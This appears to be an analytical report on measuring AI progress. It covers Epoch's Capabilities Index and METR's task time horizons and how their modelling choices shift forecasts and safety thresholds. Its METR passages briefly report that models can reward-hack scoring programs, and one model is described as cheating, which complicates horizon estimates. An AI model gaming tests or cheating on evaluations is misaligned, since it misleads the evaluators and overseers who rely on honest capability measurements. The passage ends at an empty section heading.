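*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The link function, σ, turns the difference between capability and difficulty into a score.

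Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and different slopes:

| Expected score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Model with an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same 10 points of capability add 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 47 on the other.

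Few models have taken every test. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Models that took several tests link models that took different ones. Suppose model A scores 27% on an old test, model B scores 88% on the old test and 27% on a new one, and model C scores 88% on the new test. If both tests have a slope of 1, B is 3 units above A and C is 3 units above B, so C is 6 units above A even though they have no test in common. The actual calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. It doesn't use release dates or the amount of training computation.

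The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fixed them with the language benchmark WinoGrande, while Epoch's published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch has also replaced the paper's least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives each model a range of plausible scores. In September 2026 the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting, Epoch corrects scores for guessing, and also for faulty questions if it knows the benchmark's error rate. The correction for faulty questions can be large, since 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's three lower tiers were faulty.

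Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Judging by the paper's scores for the two models that now anchor the index, that is roughly 13 ECI points a year. When they refitted their statistical model on 100 random selections of benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54 and the 95% range was 0.43 to 0.64. They also found that models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which AI companies publish their results than on other benchmarks. This difference equals less than three months of progress and was not statistically significant.

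These checks support the estimated average rate of progress more strongly than any estimated change in that rate. Randomly dropping benchmarks leaves the mix of old and new tests roughly the same, so it would not reveal a distortion that most of the new tests share.

### Current scores

Epoch AI published these scores using data from September 1, 2026, so they leave out models released since:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
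|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
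| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |

The top four models are too close to rank with confidence. Claude Fable 5's interval is 6.4 points wide, which is more than five months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

### What can bend the index without any change in the models

The link function is an assumption. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about as well as the S-curve (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). The two imply different capability gains for the same score increase near 100%. The chess rating system switched from the normal curve to the logistic curve after enough games had been played to show that weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. AI results near 0% and 100% are too noisy to show which curve fits better.

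Lewis considers the choice between common link functions a minor problem, since the broad picture would look much the same with any of them. The larger problem is the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted and stretched. Under that assumption, on every benchmark, going from 27% to 50% takes as much additional capability as going from 73% to 88%. Without the assumption, the data can show which model is more capable but not by how much.

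Sharper benchmarks can also distort measured progress. In the example of models A, B and C, if the new test has a slope of 2 instead of 1, the same scores put C only 1.5 units above B, so progress halved instead of holding steady. The statistical model can correct for this if it estimates the slope well, which requires enough models with scores in the middle of the range. When results are scarce, Epoch's method pulls a benchmark's slope toward the typical value. This is statistically sensible, but it could make progress on new benchmarks look too large if they are unusually sharp.

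The subject matter of the tests has also shifted. The older benchmarks in the index include HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense, and TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. Recent additions include FrontierCode, DeepSWE and ProofBench. Suppose models improve steadily by 5 points a year in knowledge and 15 in reasoning. An index that weights the two equally rises by 10 points a year. If newer tests bring the weight on reasoning to 90%, the index rises by 14 points a year, and the slope ratio is 1.4 even though neither skill is improving faster. The ECI does not set its weights this way, but the mix of benchmarks does influence them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

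Finally, few good tests exist at the frontier. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near zero on them. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, which guards against the worst cases. Scores still change as results come in and methods are updated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers models released up to December 2025, gave Gemini 3 Pro 154.0 points and GPT-5.2 152.0. In the September 2026 data, GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead, with 153.3 to 153.1. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 2.5 points between the two sets of scores, equal to about two months of progress at the frontier.

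### Are the intervals real?

Epoch AI considers the ECI scale linear. Its *FAQ* says that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. The absolute slope has no meaning, but a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. Epoch does not claim that every other quantity people care about is linear in ECI points. When the index launched, for example, a 5-point gain corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete.

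Epoch argues in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that a model can raise its score only by making progress on several benchmarks that are difficult for other models. If AI progress is linear, the ECI is therefore much more likely than the logarithm of the time horizon to be linear, since the time horizon is based on a narrower set of tasks. There is also some evidence that the ECI trend is regular, because the best scores of each period lie close to a straight line, or to two lines joined in 2024, even though the fit uses no dates. Ho and colleagues also found that capability scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85.

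A regular trend is useful for forecasting, but it cannot show that the scale's units are equal. Accelerating progress could also produce a straight line if the scale compressed gains toward the top.

Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals. A measurement must capture the quantity that the test is about, and that quantity must match what people care about. Scores can still rank people correctly when both matches are rough. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4. But we can't conclude that the first person is 50% better, because that would require both matches to be almost exact.

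Better statistics cannot provide both an interval scale and a known relation to general capability. A developer could select benchmarks with equal discrimination and fit a Rasch model, which would give an interval scale. But that scale would measure success at answering benchmark questions, and its relation to general capability would still be unknown. The developer could instead drop the assumption of identical curves, but could then only rank AI systems. Lewis places the ECI between these options, with some of the problems of each.

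The ECI resembles attempts to put children of different ages on one scale by linking the tests they take each year. The gaps between children grow or shrink with age depending on the statistical method, and there is little evidence about which result is right. The ECI is based on far less data. A test of human ability may have hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers, while the ECI treats each of its 59 benchmarks as a single question.

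On an extended data set, Ho and colleagues estimated that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1.0, although many people had been more impressed by the earlier step. This is hard to reconcile with a scale whose units are supposed to be equally impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller, or that sparse data made the early scores unreliable. Lewis attributes the sizes of the steps to the modelling assumptions, and so sees no reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

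Lewis accepts some comparisons of size. People can tell that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States, and they can rule out absurd scales, such as the ECI raised to the power of 250. Thermometers were once unreliable too, and physicists improved them by refining theory and instruments together. Measures of AI capability might improve in the same way, but a developer with a rate threshold has to make decisions before then.

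### The disputed acceleration of 2024

Several analyses have found that the frontier began to advance faster in 2024, around the time that developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They disagree about how much faster:

| Analysis | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, models since 2023 | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year | 1.95 |
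| Ho and colleagues, with older models added | not given | not given | about 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, models from December 2021 to December 2025 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 data | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | about 2.2 |

The last row compares non-reasoning with reasoning models instead of splitting the data at a date, and its ratio comes from Epoch's unrounded trend lines. Only one of these four estimates would have crossed a twofold rate threshold. In the third analysis, the 90% interval for the ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the change could have come between March 2023 and August 2024. That uncertainty remains even if every ECI point represents the same gain in capability.

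Lewis suspects that part of the acceleration comes from the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. If the index began to weight those skills more heavily just as models became good at them, the trend would bend upward. Lewis reran Epoch's code and found that benchmarks released since 2024 discriminate between models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Without the statistical adjustment that lowers the discrimination estimates, the figure is about 2.

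Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from April 2026, reports that progress sped up on the ECI and on two of three other measures, a time-horizon measure and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On the third, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers have not trained models for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

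Lewis treats WeirdML somewhat like a control group. It is a single benchmark with low discrimination, so it should show no bend if changes in the tests caused the bend elsewhere. The mathematics index also fits this explanation, because its only benchmark from before 2024 discriminates 30–40% less sharply than the later ones. Time horizons may have the same problem, since METR also combined older, easier tasks with harder ones.

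The agreement among the measures is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. That evidence has become weaker since then, because the ECI's 59 inputs now include METR's time horizons, WeirdML and the mathematics benchmarks.

Lewis admits that this evidence is not conclusive either. The split at 2024 is crude, and some release dates came from web searches. Progress may also have really accelerated even if newer benchmarks are sharper, since the statistical model may have estimated their slopes correctly and removed the effect. Older benchmarks might look less sharp only because most models in the data are too strong for them. Even if the index did shift toward reasoning, that could reflect a real change in what capability consists of, since reasoning may matter more as tasks get harder.

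Reasoning models were a real technical advance, so some acceleration is plausible on other grounds, but its size is much less certain. A better test would refit the index using only benchmarks that both older and newer models can partly solve, chosen to have similar slopes and a stable mix of subjects. Lewis did not refit the index on subsets, expecting that with so little data, noise would hide any change in the trend.

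### Consequences for thresholds

A level threshold depends mostly on the order in which models rank. If a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model above a certain point, stretching or compressing the scale will not change which models are above it. However, the developer should define that point by a reference model or a fixed set of tests, because refitting can move a model's score by 2 points or more. A general index can also miss a specific danger. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field, and it publishes a separate index for cyber skills.

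An alert threshold can also work on an index whose points don't all represent the same gain in capability. At 14 points a year, an alert set 5 points below the capability threshold gives about four months of warning. This only requires the index to keep rising at a predictable pace.

A rate threshold is different because it compares gains made in different parts of the scale. Suppose the best score rises from 130 to 140 in one year and from 140 to 160 in the next. The result depends on what each 10-point step is worth:

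| Value of each 10-point step | First year's gain | Second year's gain | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the step before | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 20% more than the step before | 1 | 2.64 | 2.6 |
| 20% less than the step before | 1 | 1.44 | 1.4 |

All three versions rank every model identically, and the benchmark results alone may not show which is right. The distortion is smaller when the two periods cover a narrow range of scores, but such a range usually contains fewer models and gives a noisier slope.

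A developer could avoid the philosophical problem by defining the threshold as a doubled rate on one specific index. That rule would be clear, but the developer could still change the result by adding benchmarks or changing the link function. To prevent this, it would have to fix the benchmarks and link function in advance and publish how much the ratio changes under reasonable alternatives. This matters particularly for Anthropic, because its version of the ECI includes internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot examine.

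## Task time horizons

METR's time horizon expresses capability in hours of skilled human work, a unit that has meaning outside the measure, unlike a point on a capability index. The horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A developer could set a level threshold at 8 hours, and most people would roughly understand it. But a model's horizon also depends on which tasks METR chose, whom it timed and what curve it fitted to the results.

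### How METR computes a horizon

METR starts by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and timing them on the tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They get roughly the same instructions as the models and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the share of tasks without valid human times at 29% in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

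Each model then attempts every task several times (six in the current procedure), and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR's staff also check for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without really doing the task. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and METR estimates *h* and β for the model. The formula is the S-curve of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the curve gives a 98% chance of success on one-minute tasks, 82% on one-hour tasks and 30% on 48-hour tasks.

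Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). It isn't a separate measurement, because *h* and β determine the whole curve.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who would need longer than a colleague who knows the code.

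### From a horizon to a date

If a horizon of *H* hours doubles every *D* months, it will be *H* × 2^(*m*/*D*) hours after *m* months. Setting this equal to a threshold of *T* hours and solving for *m* gives:

months until the threshold = *D* × log₂(*T*/*H*)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings remaining. A time horizon of 2 hours reaches 16 hours after three doublings, which take 12 months if each takes four months. The formula assumes that growth stays exponential, which some analysts dispute.

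A constant measurement error does less damage here than one might expect. Suppose METR's method makes every model's horizon look *k* times as long as it really is. On a logarithmic chart, all the points move up by the same distance and the doubling time stays the same. The formula then gives:

*D* × log₂(*T*/(*kH*)) = *D* × log₂(*T*/*H*) − *D* × log₂(*k*)

The last term does not depend on the threshold or the current horizon. If every horizon is overestimated by a factor of two and the doubling time is four months, the predicted date is four months too early, whether the threshold is 8 hours or 800. A tenfold error shifts the date by only 13 months.

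Errors in the human times seem to affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift a threshold crossing by nearly five months at a four-month doubling time. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring a crossing forward by about two months at most.

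ErnestScribbler could not test whether the harder tasks went to more skilled testers. If they did, METR's lengths for those tasks are shorter than the times its other testers would have needed. This error would grow with task length, so the true horizon would be rising faster than the measured one.

An error in the doubling time matters more for distant thresholds. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, and its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. That brings the date forward by 60 days for a threshold three doublings away and by 120 days for one six doublings away.

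### Half the time or four times in five

Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and about 70 minutes at 80%. If a developer had set an 8-hour threshold without specifying a success rate, the model would have exceeded it at 50% but fallen far short at 80%. The table assumes that time horizons double every four months, the pace that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's original chart.

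| Success rate required | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Months until the horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | already crossed |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 11 |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 19 |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 42 |

The last two rows come from extending the fitted curve, so the 19-second figure is not very reliable. METR does not report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

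The delay between the 50% and 80% crossings is the same for every threshold. The two horizons differ by a factor of 4^(1/β), which is 2/β doublings, so the delay is 2*D*/β months. For Opus 4.6, β is about 0.6 and the delay is a little over 13 months; for a model with a β of 1, it would be 8 months. Choosing 80% instead of 50% can therefore shift the date more than a threefold error in every human time, which would shift it by about six months.

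### METR's sensitivity analysis

By early 2026, the best models were close to the upper end of the suite, which contains no task longer than 30 hours. In March, METR examined how much its results depended on its modelling choices, using Opus 4.6 as the main example. It had just corrected a fitting mistake that made recent models' curves too shallow and so inflated their 50% horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

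When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

This happens because a logistic curve steep enough to fit the longer tasks predicts almost certain success on the very short ones, which models sometimes fail. The fitting method penalises confident mistakes heavily. A failure where the curve predicted a 99.9% chance of success is penalised ten times as heavily as one where it predicted 50%. The fitted curve is therefore shallower, so it underestimates the 80% horizon and overestimates the 50% horizon. With perfect scores on short tasks, the curve can be steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours. If horizons double every four months, perfect scores on short tasks would delay the crossing of a threshold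 set on the 50% horizon by 1.7 months and bring forward the crossing of one set on the 80% horizon by more than three months.

METR then tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length, including curves with thicker tails and simple rolling averages. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most of the methods lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% one. When METR tested the methods on task families left out of the fit, a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best. This suggests that there are too few data to estimate a separate slope for each model, which is a problem for the 80% horizon because it depends heavily on the slope.

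Leaving out the publicly available tasks made a bigger difference. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes on private tasks alone, compared with 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite, a difference equivalent to three months of progress. A handful of tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, accounted for almost all of the gap. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine because the model does well on optimisation problems generally. Still, the model would have exceeded an 8-hour threshold on the full suite but fallen just short of it on the private tasks.

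This error varies across models (the 50% horizons of most others moved by only 5% to 10%), so it also affects the measured rate of progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later. At that rate, the horizon doubles every two months. If Opus 4.6 gets its private-task horizon and Opus 4.5 stays at five hours, the doubling time is nearly five months. Against a baseline doubling time of four months, the slope ratio is 2.0 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Two models are too few to establish an acceleration, but the same few tasks would also affect the end of a longer trend line.

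METR was least sure about noise in the human times. It estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks probably rank as longest partly because somebody overestimated them, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. To gauge the effect, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks alone. The method is shaky, since adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. A cruder check, capping every task at 8 hours, lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%.

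Most of these alternatives stay inside METR's published confidence intervals, which are very wide. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, a factor of two moves the date a threshold is reached by four months in either direction, even if the trend line stays the same.

### Are equal multiples equal steps?

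On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two steps are equally hard. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 models and compared it with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. The step from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the next one, and a model's horizon could rise quickly through that range without much gain in ability.

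They also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to hours. After rescaling, the result almost coincided with METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's trend may therefore be a good record of ability even where its conversion to hours is inaccurate. For the strongest models, the different fits nearly agree.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why the straight line should continue for tasks of several days or weeks. If difficulty is flat again between, say, 50 and 200 hours, models would cross a 150-hour threshold much sooner than the formula predicts, or later if difficulty rises steeply there. Nguyen and Fithian also expect that it will be hard to extend the suite to tasks longer than 30 hours.

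### A horizon relative to people

A fixed success rate may be the wrong standard for judging whether a model matches people, since people also fail more often on long tasks. METR's testers had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for GPT-5. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead proposes measuring the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the human testers. For GPT-5 this was about 4.5 hours. On longer tasks the testers were more reliable, because their success rate fell more slowly as task length increased.

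This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the standard 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If both trends continued, models would reach month-long tasks in December 2026 on the first measure and in November 2030 on the second.

The result depends heavily on the human curve. Write the log-odds of success as *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*), with one pair of numbers for the model and another for people. The curves cross where:

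log₂(*t*) = (*a* of the model − *a* of people) / (*b* of the model − *b* of people)

When the human and model slopes are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the horizon becomes extremely large. The human slope was 0.38. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a slope of 0.58, a gap of 0.20, and its human-relative horizon was 440 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released shortly afterwards, had a slope of 0.40, a gap of only 0.02, and its horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

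The post warns readers not to take that figure literally. METR's human curve implies a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks. If that rate were 50%, the post reports, the horizon of Opus 4.5 would fall to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A 50% baseline is plausible because METR gives little weight to its human success rates, as the testers had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

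The post's forecast of when models will beat people at every task length is more stable. It moves from September 2026 with the measured baseline to the end of December with the stronger one, and to April 2027 if people succeed on 80% of 16-hour tasks. Those dates also depend on an accelerating curve. Comparing models with people makes sense for a threshold about replacing researchers, but METR would first need to pay people well enough to keep working on the long tasks.

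### Running out of long tasks

To find a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can solve and some that it can't. Understanding AI reported in April 2026 that Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. The 95% interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a four-month doubling time, a horizon would take more than 14 months to grow from the low end of that range to the high end. METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

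Even before the suite saturated, it had too few tasks near the leading models' horizons. In 2025, those horizons were 1 to 4 hours, and only 14 tasks fell in that range, according to *How to game the METR plot*. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could have improved its models' horizons by training on similar material, even unintentionally. The enlarged suite of January 2026 had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

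Claude Mythos Preview was too strong for that suite as well. METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. With five tasks, solving three instead of two raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, past the 50% threshold. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

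Such an estimate is still precise enough for a low threshold. The bottom of the interval is above 8 hours, so Mythos Preview had almost certainly crossed an 8-hour threshold at a 50% success rate. For a 24-hour threshold, the interval allows a crossing anywhere from nearly five months in the past to six months in the future. The estimate is least useful for a threshold based on the rate of growth, because "at least 16 hours" sets no upper limit on the slope. If analysts enter the model's time horizon as exactly 16 hours, they may introduce a false slowdown.

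Saturation also leaves some models without a robust horizon estimate. In June, METR could not give one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Metavert presents this as a case of a model cheating. An evaluator can count a successful run that involved cheating as a success or a failure, or discard it, and near the top of the suite a few such decisions can change the estimate considerably.

### The November 2026 update

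METR published new estimates on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old suite, as well as open-ended tasks that a program cannot score.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It credits The Information for both figures. If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a threshold of one working month (about 167 hours) is about two doublings away, or a little over seven months.

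This is faster than Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January, although the change of suite makes the comparison rough. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year pointed to just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. A four-month doubling time gives 40 hours after a year from the same starting point. The two doubling times looked hard to tell apart in January, but by November they implied horizons that differed by a factor of two.

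The longer tasks add their own uncertainty because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Independent errors partly cancel out across many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate long projects would not. If experts estimated every long task at twice its true length, models would cross a long threshold 3.6 months later than predicted.

The open-ended tasks address another weakness of the old suite, which consisted of work with clear, checkable answers. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest, at "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such judgment matters for a threshold on automated research, because a research scientist has to decide what is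 worth trying. But METR has too few of these tasks to estimate a doubling time.

The difference between test tasks and everyday work may be large. Faisal reports calculations by Ramez Naam, an author and investor, based on internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as high. If these ratios stay constant, a threshold defined by real work would be reached about a year and a half after the same threshold on METR's tasks. If the ratios grow, so will the delay.

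## The shape of the trend, and whether it runs over time or compute

A forecast with a constant doubling time assumes that growth is exponential. Other curves fit the measured time horizons about as well, and each gives a different date for the same threshold. Developers also have to choose whether to plot the trend against release dates or training compute. Most charts of AI progress use release dates, but part of the progress came from training models with more compute. If compute grows more slowly in future, a trend drawn over time may give dates that are too early.

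### Four kinds of curve

In these equations, *h* is the time horizon of the best model, *t* is time in months, and the other letters are constants that analysts estimate from past models.

| Shape | Equation | Pace of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *h* = *a* + *bt* | The same number of hours every month |
| Exponential | *h* = *a*e^(*bt*) | Doubles every ln 2 / *b* months |
| Faster than exponential | *h* = *a*e^(*bt* + *ct*²), with *c* > 0 | Each doubling takes less time than the one before |
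| Levelling off (S-curve) | *h* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))) | Nearly exponential at first, then slows toward a ceiling, *K* |

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 2 hours, growing at a pace that would double it in four months. The next table shows how many months the horizon would take to reach each of three thresholds. In the faster-than-exponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The S-curve has a ceiling of 100 hours.

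| Shape | 16 hours | 64 hours | 2,048 hours (about a working year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 40 | 179 | 5,904 |
| Exponential | 12 | 20 | 40 |
| Faster than exponential | 11 | 16 | 26 |
| S-curve | 13 | 26 | never |

All the curves except the straight line reach 16 hours within about two months of each other. Misjudging the current horizon by a factor of 1.5 would move that date just as much, so it would be hard to tell from results up to 16 hours which curve is right. The predicted time to reach a working year ranges from 26 months to never.

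An S-curve is hard to recognise early because it starts out almost exponential. If *h* is the time horizon and *K* is its ceiling, the curve falls below the exponential by the fraction *h*/*K*, which is 10% at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% at half of it. METR's estimates for a single model are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so evaluators might not notice the slowdown until the horizon reaches about half its ceiling.

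Curves that rise faster than exponentially cause a different problem for rate thresholds, because they have no constant baseline rate. In the example, the doubling time shrinks from four months to two after 20 months. A company would then cross a twofold rate threshold even though progress had stayed on its original curve. The same curve reaches infinity after 40 months, so it must stop matching actual progress before then.

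A straight line is the only trend shape that is easy to rule out. Nguyen and Fithian put the time horizon of GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 4 minutes, and GPT-5 reached 137 minutes in August 2025. A straight line through these two points gives 3.4 hours for November 2026, when the best models could handle tasks of about a working week.

### Four fits to METR's data

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, compares several trend curves using results from METR's enlarged task suite for models up to GPT-5.2. It uses Bayesian item response theory to estimate task difficulty, model ability and the trend over time together, whereas METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits a trend to those horizons.

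The author tried four curves for ability, which runs on roughly the same scale as the logarithm of the horizon. "Linear" ability growth therefore means exponential growth in hours. The curves predicted task results almost equally well, but their forecasts diverge. The table gives the average predicted date and, in brackets, the 95% interval:

| Ability over time | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
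|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The post uses a 125-year horizon because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has connected it with automated coding. The average dates for reaching a one-month horizon under linear and quadratic growth are 10 months apart, compared with 31 months for a 125-year horizon. The choice of curve therefore matters much more when a developer sets a distant threshold.

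The author notes that all the intervals are too narrow because the calculation treats the human task times as exact. The power law allowed for growth slower or faster than exponential, and the data favoured faster. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the data gave no information about the date. Cotra warns that compounding acceleration would, on a naive extrapolation, bring superintelligence within a year. That warning therefore needs support from evidence about how AI speeds up research, which these horizon data cannot provide.

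A METR researcher replied that the organisation has results going back to 2019, and guessed that exponential growth or a slightly faster power law would fit that whole period best. The author added the older models and found little change in how the curves compared, but a single smooth curve fit poorly around a visible kink. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's updated estimates, reports that horizons doubled every 7 months over the long run and about every 3.5 months among recent models, or 3.3-fold growth a year compared with about 10-fold. Two exponential stretches joined at a kink can look much like one curve that bends smoothly upward.

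Newer models give the upward-bending curves slight support. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as in November 2026, they will reach a working month in mid-2027 and a calendar month of 720 hours in early 2028. Both dates fall before the linear interval begins and inside the quadratic and power-law intervals. But the later date is only about a month before the linear interval, and METR had changed its test suite in the meantime.

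### Are the 80% horizons too long?

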